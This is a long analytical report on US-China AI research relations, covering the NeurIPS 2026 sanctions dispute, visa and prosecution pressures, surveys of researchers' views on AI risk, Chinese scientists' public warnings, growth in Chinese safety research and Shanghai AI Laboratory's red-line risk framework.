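On March 23 the San Diego foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for the 2026 conference with a rule that NeurIPS would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government search tool covering dozens of Chinese entities, including AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk. The rule appeared to exclude Huawei and SenseTime as well.

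Two days later the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional body for computer scientists, called on researchers not to submit papers or help with the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Some scientists in America joined the protest, including Jiang Nan, an associate professor at the University of Illinois, who had reviewed papers for NeurIPS since 2020 but declined to in 2026.

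The organizers changed the rule within four days. NeurIPS (2026) apologized publicly and said the link covered far more restrictions than the conference legally had to follow, which it blamed on a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers. The corrected rule applies only to a narrower list, which The Wire China describes as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

The reversal did not end the Chinese response. On March 27, the China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) stopped funding for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". Papers at NeurIPS 2026 would also no longer count as representative achievements in applications for the association's own projects. This is narrower than The Wire China's account, which describes a refusal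 to count the papers when assessing scientists' work. The association still recognizes the academic influence of such papers if Chinese professional societies have evaluated them fairly.

Even so, one scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit, for fear that a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another scientist was undecided because his co-authors worked in different regions and had different constraints. This is difficult for international teams because they can submit a paper to only one conference at a time, and an American who needs a NeurIPS publication may have a co-author in China whose career it could now hurt.

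Chinese scientific bodies also approached the organizers of domestic AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organizing committee, wrote that researchers "cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". If a Chinese conference became as prestigious as NeurIPS, scientists in China could build a career with much less contact with foreign colleagues.

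NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on December 6, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. The 2025 conference also had satellite meetings, in Mexico City and Copenhagen (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025). The choice of cities helps people who can't get an American visa, but a student who goes to Paris won't meet a professor who goes to Atlanta. The list of institutions on the 2026 papers will be the first good evidence of how many Chinese researchers stayed away.

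### Visas, prosecutions and suspicion in the United States

The American pressures began earlier and affect individuals more directly. Sheehan and Zhuang write that, starting in 2018, the US government introduced or proposed restrictions on student visas, and officials discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Students also faced long delays renewing their visas, and some didn't know whether they could finish their degrees.

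Visa trouble limits contact even for researchers who never lose their status. Many Chinese researchers are wary of leaving the United States because officials might not let them back in, according to a New York Times article reprinted by The Star. That makes it hard to visit a former classmate's laboratory in Beijing or attend a conference in Europe. The researchers with the most friends and colleagues in both countries may therefore be among those who travel least between them. The problem also affects other foreign workers. Google warned employees on US visas against international travel because of embassy delays, according to a Business Insider report that The Star also carried.

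The pandemic made travel even harder. In February 2020 the United States barred foreign nationals who had been in China in the previous two weeks, and in March China limited arrivals too. China reopened in 2023, but at the end of 2025 daily flights between the two countries were still below 30 percent of their pre-pandemic level.

Criminal cases also frightened people. The first Trump administration launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage, but it ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage, The Wire China reports. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed on further investigation. Even a collapsed case can still discourage contact, because other professors see that ordinary academic ties might get them investigated when they have done nothing wrong.

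In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent reported feeling racially profiled by the US government. The survey covered academics in general, not just AI researchers, and it didn't measure how often officials singled people out. Several Chinese engineers and researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices, or those of friends and colleagues. Nobody knows how common this is, but people who hear a few such stories can decide to leave their laptops at home or cancel a trip.

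Most established researchers have stayed in the United States despite these pressures. Of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 were still at American institutions after six years. The pressures seem to have had more effect on what researchers are willing to do there. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he sees "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading public university said that everyone overreacts to be on the safe side, and that his department now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

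Ren's impression and the count of 141 joint papers at a single conference may both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. Joint work is a small part of either country's research, so a computer scientist in New York could easily know nobody who does it. Professors may also be dropping less formal contacts, such as talks and visits, that publication databases don't record.

Tension inside companies can have a similar effect. One of the two researchers called Yao Shunyu wrote in 2025 that he left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives publicly described China as a serious security threat. He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with that description, but he saw no way to stay.

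### The case for restrictions and the case against

The US government has also restricted joint research with Chinese entities, especially in advanced AI, and curbed American investment in Chinese AI startups. There are serious reasons for these measures, since advanced AI has military uses and companies never publish much of what they learn while building their best models. Some of that knowledge is in code and training data, which a spy could copy, and some is practical experience, which people take with them when they change jobs. Yang Zhilin, for example, took his American training to a rival without stealing anything when he moved from Carnegie Mellon to Moonshot AI.

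Theft is a real danger too. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. The Star cites this as evidence that Silicon Valley's fears about Chinese spies are "not unfounded". The breach is a good argument for better computer security, but a weaker one for limits on hiring or co-authorship, since a hacker doesn't need a visa or a job at the company.

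Sheehan and other analysts accept that espionage is a risk but think the benefits of hiring and working with Chinese researchers far outweigh it. Helen Toner of CSET said American companies see a wider crackdown on Chinese talent as a real threat to their lead. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* argues that openness was for decades a strategic advantage as well as an ideal, because it helped make the United States the center of world science and attracted many of the best students and scientists.

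The publication data somewhat strengthen this argument. Joint papers are a larger share of American AI research than of Chinese research, so ending them would affect proportionally more American work. But the share of papers does not measure how much each side learns. A handful of projects with a leading American laboratory could be worth more to a Chinese team than hundreds of ordinary papers, and people worried about technology transfer will care most about those projects.

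Much of the disagreement is about what to restrict. Anyone in Beijing can read a published paper, whether or not a Chinese scientist helped write it. A ban on co-authorship therefore protects little except the unpublished data, code and know-how that collaborators share while working together. Controls on access to unreleased models and internal code would protect these more directly, and would still allow a professor to lecture in Shanghai or submit a paper with a former student.

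## What do surveys show about how worried they are?

Surveys give little reason to think that AI researchers from China worry less about AI than American researchers do, and on a few questions they seem to worry slightly more. But the evidence is limited, because the surveys of leading researchers either reached very few people living in China or combined their answers with other people's. Surveys inside China mostly reached students and a mixed group of people who knew something about AI.

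### Conference authors in 2019

The most detailed comparison of researchers from the two countries is now seven years old. In September and October 2019, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About 17 percent of those contacted replied, for a total of 524 respondents. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later, so the answers show what researchers thought before most of the public had used a language model.

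Three of the average scores bear on safety.

| Question | Maximum score | First degree in China | First degree in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI safety | 4 | 1.98 | 2.48 |
| Importance of value alignment | 3 | 2.53 | 2.19 |
| Importance of managing US-China competition | 3 | 2.26 | 1.90 |

Researchers with a Chinese degree said they knew less about AI safety than the American-educated group did, but they gave more weight to both value alignment and managing the rivalry between China and the United States. Value alignment means making AI systems pursue what people actually want, and it is the technical problem most closely connected with loss of control.

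These averages come from small groups, often about 15 to 45 people per question, so chance could explain some of the gaps. A gap's standard error measures how much it would typically vary if the team repeated the survey with different people. For familiarity with AI safety, the gap is 0.50 and its standard error is about 0.23, a ratio of about 2.2. Statisticians conventionally call a gap significant if this ratio is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.95, so the true difference could be almost nothing or nearly a full point.

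The alignment gap is 0.34 in the opposite direction and is just short of statistical significance. Its confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.7, so the data are consistent with a sizable difference or none. Even the significant result needs some caution, because comparing more questions makes it more likely that at least one gap will look significant by chance. With a dozen independent comparisons and no real differences, that would happen about 46 percent of the time.

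Researchers who are less familiar with AI safety aren't necessarily less concerned. In 2019 "AI safety" was a term used mostly by a fairly small English-speaking community, and a researcher could care about whether systems do what people want without having followed that community's work. Nothing in the two results suggests that Chinese-educated researchers thought the problem unimportant.

But these are mostly the views of Chinese researchers abroad, because only 21 respondents were known to live in China. Many of those abroad had American colleagues and had probably heard about AI safety from them. Researchers who never left China may have been even less familiar with it, and the survey can't show whether they rated alignment as highly.

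The team also asked whom researchers trusted to develop and use AI in the public interest. Respondents overall had a lot of trust in international and scientific organizations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. The trust in international organizations is encouraging for anyone who wants an agreement, but people with Chinese degrees were a minority of the sample, so these overall ratings may not describe their views.

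### The chance of extinction and the most pressing worry

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run a larger and more recent set of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. All had published at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording.

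Sixty-eight percent of these researchers thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. A poll that finds people in China optimistic about AI therefore doesn't show that they dismiss the risk of catastrophe.

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat more worried than average. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was higher than other respondents', according to *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods (Grace, 2025). They also expected machines to surpass people at every task at an earlier date. The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 all showed this difference in timing between researchers educated in Asia and those educated in North America.

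Chinese graduates probably made up most of the Asian group, given how many NeurIPS authors studied in China, but respondents from India, South Korea or Japan could account for part of the difference.

Non-response probably made the overall sample look a little less worried than the field was. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84 percent as likely to answer as the average person invited. Grace concludes that an unbiased survey would find researchers expecting AI to arrive sooner and be more dangerous.

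The forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Some respondents gave the year by which human-level AI would have a given chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible by a given year. The second group put the 50 percent point 34 years away, twice as far as the first. The combined forecast also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so answers from 2023 may be a poor guide to what the same people think in December 2026. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

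A survey from University College London gives a very different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They asked people to describe the one thing about AI that worried them most, rather than to estimate probabilities. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and adding answers about alignment and control brings the total to at most about 7 percent. Malicious use, other misuse, misinformation and lost jobs all came up more often than existential risk, though no worry accounted for more than 11 percent of the answers.

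O'Donovan and colleagues see their result as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, and they criticize AI Impacts for asking researchers to estimate its probability. But the two surveys measure different things, so low rankings for existential risk are compatible with a median estimate of 5 percent. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction may still worry most about faked videos, because those are already common. Grace also found the same 5 percent median among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI, so the result can't be due to committed activists.

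In the London survey, 8 percent of the 3,765 respondents who named the country where they worked named China. That is about 300 people, compared with 21 in the 2019 survey. A random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, compared with more than 20 for a sample of 21. But O'Donovan and colleagues combine the answers from China with everyone else's. They checked whether researchers in the United Kingdom differed from the rest on major issues, and a similar check for China would be an easy way to improve the evidence.

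Even a separate result for China would need careful reading. The team offered the questionnaire only in English and invited people who had posted papers in English, so it missed researchers who work mainly in Chinese. The response rate was also low. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that matches the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. They analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of those invited, which is the figure Grace uses, compared with 15 percent for the AI Impacts survey of 2023.

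*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's longer report from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. This makes the 3 percent figure weaker evidence of complacency.

### Why a poll in China found both 27 and 91 percent support

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing center run by the scientist Zeng Yi, surveyed people in China online about the letter, and 566 had responded by April 4. The center's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports that 27.4 percent supported the pause. But 90.8 percent said that an "ethics, safety, and governance framework"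 should be mandatory for every large model used in social services.

The figure for a pause is low partly because the survey offered more than one kind of pause. Another 5.7 percent wanted a six-month pause on all large-model research, which brings total support for some kind of pause to 33 percent. Fewer than a third of respondents (30.6 percent) opposed a pause, and 29.5 percent thought it would have no effect. People in this last group may have been very worried about AI but doubted that laboratories would stop.

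A mandatory framework was much easier to support than the pause. Among people who opposed the pause, 82.7 percent supported the framework. The question did not mention drawbacks such as delayed products or lost research, and it left the content of the framework open. The question was also about models in use, so a respondent could favor strict rules for a medical chatbot while wanting research to continue without slowing down. The double meaning of *anquan* may have raised support further, because people who wanted protection from hackers or stricter control of content could agree as readily as people who feared loss of control.

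Respondents' comments suggest that worries about extreme outcomes extended beyond the West. Supporters of a pause mentioned models that nobody can explain, loss of control, threats to human existence and unemployment. Opponents wrote that large models would bring more benefits than harms, that development and governance should go together, or that nobody would really stop. A few thought the discussion exaggerated what AI could do.

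This poll reported AI practitioners' answers separately, which most polls of the Chinese public do not. Among people working on large models, 45.7 percent opposed the pause, more than in any other field, while 81.4 percent supported mandatory rules. Among other AI and machine-learning researchers, 93.2 percent supported mandatory rules. In both groups, more than 27 percent wanted some kind of pause. That support is notable because a pause might have interrupted their own work, although a pause on models stronger than GPT-4, then the leading public model, would have affected American laboratories first.

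The center doesn't give the size of these groups, but we can work out a likely number for the large-model practitioners. The smallest group that could produce both 45.7 and 81.4 percent, to the two decimal places in the original, is 70 people, of whom 32 opposed a pause and 57 supported mandatory rules. If there were 70 and they were a random sample, the confidence interval for opposition to a pause would run from about 35 to 57 percent. But the sample probably wasn't random, since people who answer a questionnaire about an open letter within a week are likely to be unusually interested in the subject. The center also doesn't explain how it recruited respondents or indicate how senior they were.

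### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

A year later, Corvino and Li, two researchers at Peking University, asked students about many of the same issues. Their *Survey* (2024) covers 1,028 students, split almost evenly between Tsinghua and Peking University. They advertised the questionnaire in April 2024 on online forums open only to each university's current students, and paid each respondent up to 20 yuan ($2.80).

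Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 percent disagreed. Yet 85.3 percent wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. (The article's summary misprints this as 31 percent.) Thirty-five percent favored a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale systems, and 43 percent opposed it. Students could answer that they were neutral or uncertain, but not that a pause wouldn't work, which may partly explain why more of them were opposed than in the Beijing center's poll.

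Only 17 percent of students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64 percent disagreed. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI with the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The two rankings are consistent because a student can think AI is less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and still regard extinction as the worst thing AI might do.

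Corvino and Li conclude that these students worry less about AI than people in the United States and Europe. Some of their comparisons support this. In American polls from 2023, between 51 and 61 percent of adults supported a pause, and in one of those polls 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction.

Other comparisons don't support it. American adults also ranked AI last among similar causes of extinction, and the students were more worried than Americans about AI's effects on their daily lives. When Corvino and Li asked about those effects in the same words as an American poll, 49 percent of the students said they worried little or not at all, compared with 72 percent of the Americans. The comparisons are also between young people at two elite universities and a cross-section of American adults, surveyed a year apart, so age and education could account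 for some of the differences.

On the most interesting question for an international agreement, about 61 percent of students disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26 percent agreed. Corvino and Li interpret this as students leaning toward seeing cooperation as necessary. That is probably right for many of them, but someone who thinks AI will be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also disagree with the statement. Asking about a specific agreement would give better evidence, especially if the question mentioned what China would have to give up.

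Some of these students will become leading researchers, but most will not, because the forums are open to students of every subject. Corvino and Li found that Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than Peking University students did, and were less likely to think it would ever become more intelligent than people. If people in China who know more about AI tend to be more doubtful about very advanced AI, students' opinions could be a poor guide to those of researchers. But the difference between the two universities may have other causes.

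### The missing survey of researchers in China

These surveys miss leading researchers based in China in different ways.

| Survey | Date of answers | Respondents | Coverage of researchers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | September–October 2019 | 524 conference authors | 21 known to live in China |
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence | March–April 2023 | 566 people in China | Some AI practitioners, perhaps 70 of them in large-model work |
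| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading venues | Comparison by region of first degree, including Asia |
| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | Students only |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | About 300 working in China, combined with the rest |

Zeng's center also polled students and scholars in AI-related fields in China, a group closer to the researchers this report covers. According to Corvino and Li, 76 percent of them thought "strong AI", meaning human-level AI or beyond, was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2047. The poll therefore offers no sign that researchers in China shared the shorter forecasts of Asian-educated researchers in the international surveys, though the definitions differ too much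 for a close comparison.

Surveys of AI researchers in China about risk are hard to find for 2025 or 2026. The March 2026 paper by O'Donovan and colleagues uses answers from 2024. More recent surveys tend to cover how scientists use AI. Yicai's *China Is Making Most Effective Use of AI in Research*, for example, describes a survey by the publisher Elsevier of more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries. Sixty-eight percent of the Chinese respondents said AI tools gave them more choices, compared with 29 percent of the Americans. This shows enthusiasm for AI as a tool among scientists in all fields, but people who like using it for research can still fear what a much more capable system might do.

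The lack of recent data matters because DeepSeek's success, stronger open models and the Chinese government's own warnings about loss of control could all have changed opinions since the student survey, and not necessarily in the same direction. Several of China's best-known scientists have spoken publicly about catastrophic risks, but that isn't enough to tell what the thousands of other researchers think.

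### Can people in China answer freely?

Researchers and students in China may hesitate to criticize government policy in a questionnaire, even an anonymous one. Corvino and Li say this was difficult to control for. They did not publish anyone's identity, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment. WeChat is China's main messaging app, and its accounts are usually linked to a phone number registered in the owner's name, so a cautious student might not have felt anonymous.

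This kind of pressure would affect some answers more than others. The Chinese government supports AI regulation and says it wants international cooperation, and most students took the same positions. Some of that support may be politeness or caution. But support for regulation can be high without political pressure. In American polls, between 55 and 82 percent of adults favored some form of it, depending on the question. Optimism about AI also fits official policy, since the Communist Party's leadership considers the technology central to China's economic future. Students with doubts about rapid development might have kept them to themselves, so the survey could understate support for a pause.

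The question about extinction was less politically sensitive. By April 2024 China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, and the government was promoting its own plan for governing AI worldwide. A student could call AI a threat to humanity, or dismiss the idea, without clearly contradicting the authorities. Censorship therefore explains the low concern about extinction less well than it explains the high support for regulation.

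The students also didn't avoid every politically awkward subject. Twenty-seven percent ranked surveillance or loss of privacy as the top AI risk, more than any other risk, although the Chinese state makes heavy use of cameras and facial recognition. The question didn't mention the government, which may have made the answer feel safer. Still, students who were very afraid of giving a politically unwelcome answer could easily have picked misinformation.

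Researchers abroad may also have reasons to be careful. Someone with parents in China and a temporary American visa might prefer not to rate either government's trustworthiness. Employees of any company may be reluctant to call its products dangerous, so getting candid answers is a problem for surveys of American laboratories too.

Survey designers have a partial remedy called a list experiment. They randomly divide respondents into two groups, show each group a list of statements, and ask each person only how many they agree with, not which ones. The lists are identical except that one also includes a sensitive statement, such as "China should slow down AI development". If the average count is 2.3 with the sensitive statement and 2.0 without it, the designers can estimate that about 30 percent of people agree with it without anyone having to reveal their own view.

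However, a list experiment needs many participants. With 1,028 students in two equal groups, and counts that typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the margin of error would be around 12 percentage points. A direct question to a random sample of the same size would have a margin of three points. There are far fewer leading AI researchers in China than students, and they are harder to recruit, so a list experiment could detect only a large difference between what they say and what they think.

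## What do leading scientists and laboratories in China say and do about AI risk?

Several of China's most senior computer scientists have warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some run important laboratories. Chinese research on the most serious risks has grown several-fold since 2023. Companies moved more slowly. Many signed a safety pledge in 2024, but they published very few test results until late 2026, when some of the largest began to disclose more and withhold some capabilities.

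What leading scientists and laboratories say and do can't replace the missing survey of researchers in China, because it only covers those who chose to speak or act. But they are named, so outsiders can compare a scientist's statements with what that scientist's laboratory does.

### Six scientists who warn of serious harm

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, is the most eminent of these scientists. The Economist reported in August 2024 that he considered AI a greater existential risk to humans than nuclear or biological weapons. He has also backed research on AI systems that could be mathematically proven safe.

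Zhang Ya-Qin is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He earned his doctorate in the United States, spent many years at Microsoft and later became president of Baidu, the Chinese search company. He wants developers to register AI agents so that a person or company is responsible for each one, and to spend a tenth of their large-model budgets on studying risks. He and Yao also wrote a 2024 paper in the journal *Science* with the Canadian scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In it, they asked large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

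Zeng Yi, whose center ran the 2023 poll on the pause letter, earned his degrees in China. He told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. He thinks nobody has found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses or given a future superintelligence a practical reason to protect humans. His laboratories also work on the problem. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for frontier risks. Zeng is the last of its 21 authors and has posts at five organizations, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

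The 2026 essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three others who get less attention abroad. Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit laboratory. In 2015 he wrote about a "superbrain" that might match or surpass the human brain, and predicted that people would know by 2025 whether this was possible. He was hopeful but admitted that humanity might meet either angels or devils. In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

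Huang signed the March 2023 pause letter, but in a 2025 interview he said the right response to danger was to speed up defenses. He compared capabilities to a spear and safety to a shield, and said nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp. The essay points out that his laboratory, BAAI, has not been a major producer of safety research, so its spending doesn't match his advice.

Zhou Bowen's laboratory comes closer to doing what he says. Zhou worked at IBM in the United States for more than a decade, led AI at the retailer JD.com and now directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institution. He complains that work on safety lags behind work on capabilities, and he proposes an "AI-45° Law" under which the two should advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. The law is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common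 unit, so nobody can measure whether a laboratory is on the line.

The paper behind the idea sorts safety methods into three layers. In the first, developers train a system to behave approximately as people want. The second lets people inspect the system and intervene, and in the third the system checks its own actions against the values it is supposed to hold. According to the essay, this is a list of promising research areas rather than a plan, and the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1, a model from Zhou's "safe by design" program, in much the same way as ordinary models are trained. But the laboratory has also done some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, according to the essay.

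Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978 and spent two years at the University of Illinois, worries about systems that already exist. In 2022 he said people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control" while they are still rudimentary. He meant that engineers can't reliably predict or explain what a neural network will do. Zhang thinks intelligence and control inherently conflict, because a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent. He has also warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", which the essay takes to mean something like having long-term goals and planning to achieve them. As chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, he has a commercial reason to stress the danger, though he was making similar arguments before ChatGPT was released.

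Other senior figures share at least part of this concern. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party's leadership on AI, warned at the 2025 World AI Conference that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event. Concordia AI is a Beijing organization that works on AI safety and tracks the field in China.

### Scientists who put development first or doubt the danger

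Zhu Songchun directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed program to build AGI. He earned his doctorate at Harvard and taught for many years at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China in 2020. In August 2024, The Economist reported his argument that AI development is as important to China as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the program that gave the country nuclear weapons and its first satellite. If AI is a national project of that kind, falling behind is itself dangerous, and a pause would carry large risks. Zhu's group has also done safety-related work, including a 2022 paper in *Science Robotics* on robots that learn what their users value, but he treats this as part of building better machines.

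Ma Yi of the University of Hong Kong doubts that today's systems are intelligent enough to be dangerous in the way Yao fears. He studied at Berkeley and held professorships there and at Illinois. He considers the ability to correct and extend knowledge the mark of intelligence, and argues that language models store and reproduce a great deal of knowledge but can't do either of these on their own. This argument looks weaker in December 2026 than it did in 2023, because AI systems have proved theorems that people had not. It also doesn't cover misuse, because a criminal can benefit from a model that only reproduces knowledge.

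Some institutions fall between these positions. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a large state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape human control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term.

| Scientist | Main post | American experience |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua | About thirty years |
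| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean at Tsinghua | Doctorate and industry career |
| Zeng Yi | Head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | No degree |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of BAAI | No degree |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | More than a decade at IBM |
| Zhang Bo | Dean at Tsinghua | Two years at Illinois |
| Zhu Songchun | Director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Doctorate and long career at UCLA |
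| Ma Yi | Professor at the University of Hong Kong | Doctorate and professorships |

Among these eight well-known people, those who worry about AI risk haven't consistently spent more time in America than those who don't. Zhu and Ma have spent longer there than most of those who warn of catastrophe, while Zeng and Huang, who do warn of it, have no American degree. Eight people are far too few for a general rule, but their backgrounds are a reason to doubt that Chinese scientists simply picked up their fears from American colleagues.

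### What the 2023 and 2025 statements ask of a signer

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi both signed it. A signer agrees that the risk is real enough to deserve serious attention, but does not endorse a law, a pause or a treaty. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, and their companies kept building more capable models, which the statement did not rule out.

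The October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute is much more demanding. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed, but the heads of the three American companies did not.

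Zhang therefore supports a ban on superintelligence, which the American executives who signed with him in 2023 do not. But the later statement leaves out the details a government would need: a limit on computing power, a way to recognize a model on the way to superintelligence, and someone to enforce the ban. A Chinese scientist can sign it without opposing any model that a Chinese company has released.

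The pause letter Huang signed was more specific, since it named a duration and a model, GPT-4. He later claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had still not released GPT-5 by mid-2025. The essay calls this implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

### How much safety research do Chinese groups publish?

Papers take more effort than signatures, so they are better evidence of what scientists take seriously. Concordia AI has counted safety papers since 2023. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it collected papers on frontier safety with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It included work on large models and on AI for scientific research, but left out studies of smaller systems. The count averaged nearly 15 papers a month over the six months to May 2024, up from six a month over the previous seven months.

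Concordia also looked for research groups with a sustained interest in frontier safety. It recorded the last two or three authors listed on each paper, who usually guide the work, and counted a group if one of them had at least three frontier safety papers. Eleven groups qualified, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Concordia's previous list had 13, but its criteria were looser. Eight of the 11 had a senior author who had won or been a finalist for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who ranked among the most cited 2 percent in the field.

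In its July 2026 edition, Concordia counted 57 AI safety papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia also identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten.

The monthly number of papers has nearly quadrupled in two years. The comparison is rough, because it sets a single month against a six-month average, and AI research as a whole has also grown. Fifty-seven papers a month is a tiny part of China's AI research, but it is enough to show that the subject no longer depends on a few famous professors.

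Publishing a paper about safety also doesn't prove that a researcher is worried. The 2024 report includes Ma Yi's work on a network that people could understand mathematically as an example of interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Ma doubts that current models are dangerous, but his research could still help make AI safer. Similarly, a student might study how to stop attacks on chatbots because the problem is interesting or because companies will pay for a solution.

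Alignment was the most common topic in 2024, and some groups had begun to test models for power-seeking and for help with chemical weapons. Interpretability was rare. A commenter on the essay about Huang, Zhou and Zhang searched CSET's map of scientific literature and found only eight clusters of AI safety papers with a Chinese share above 10 percent. Three were about attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. The search was informal, but it agrees with Concordia's description of such work as a Chinese strength.

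Lack of money may limit how far the research spreads. Nick Corvino, who co-wrote the survey of Tsinghua and Peking University students, argued in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs. There are no published figures on how much funding they receive. If Corvino is right, most of the work will stay in universities and state laboratories, where scientists depend on official funding and may find it harder to criticize a company the government favors.

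### How Shanghai AI Laboratory classifies risk

Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest in turning concern about AI risk into a procedure. In July 2025, it and Concordia published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that sets red lines and yellow lines. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, such as a model giving decisive help to someone who wants to start an epidemic. A yellow line is an early warning that a model's abilities are approaching a red line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which introduced the yellow line, describes it as an addition to schemes such as the responsible scaling policy of Anthropic, an American company.

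Testers place a model in one of three zones. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine testing and monitoring. A model between the yellow and red lines is in the yellow zone, where the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. A model that crosses a red line is in the red zone, and the developer should suspend development, release or both.

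Testers decide where a model belongs by considering three things together. The first is enabling capability, meaning what the model can do, such as explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The second is the threat source, which could be a terrorist group with a laboratory or the model itself if its goals are wrong. The third is the deployment environment, including who can use the model and whether anyone monitors them. The same ability is less dangerous in a model that only a few supervised scientists can use than in one that anyone can download.

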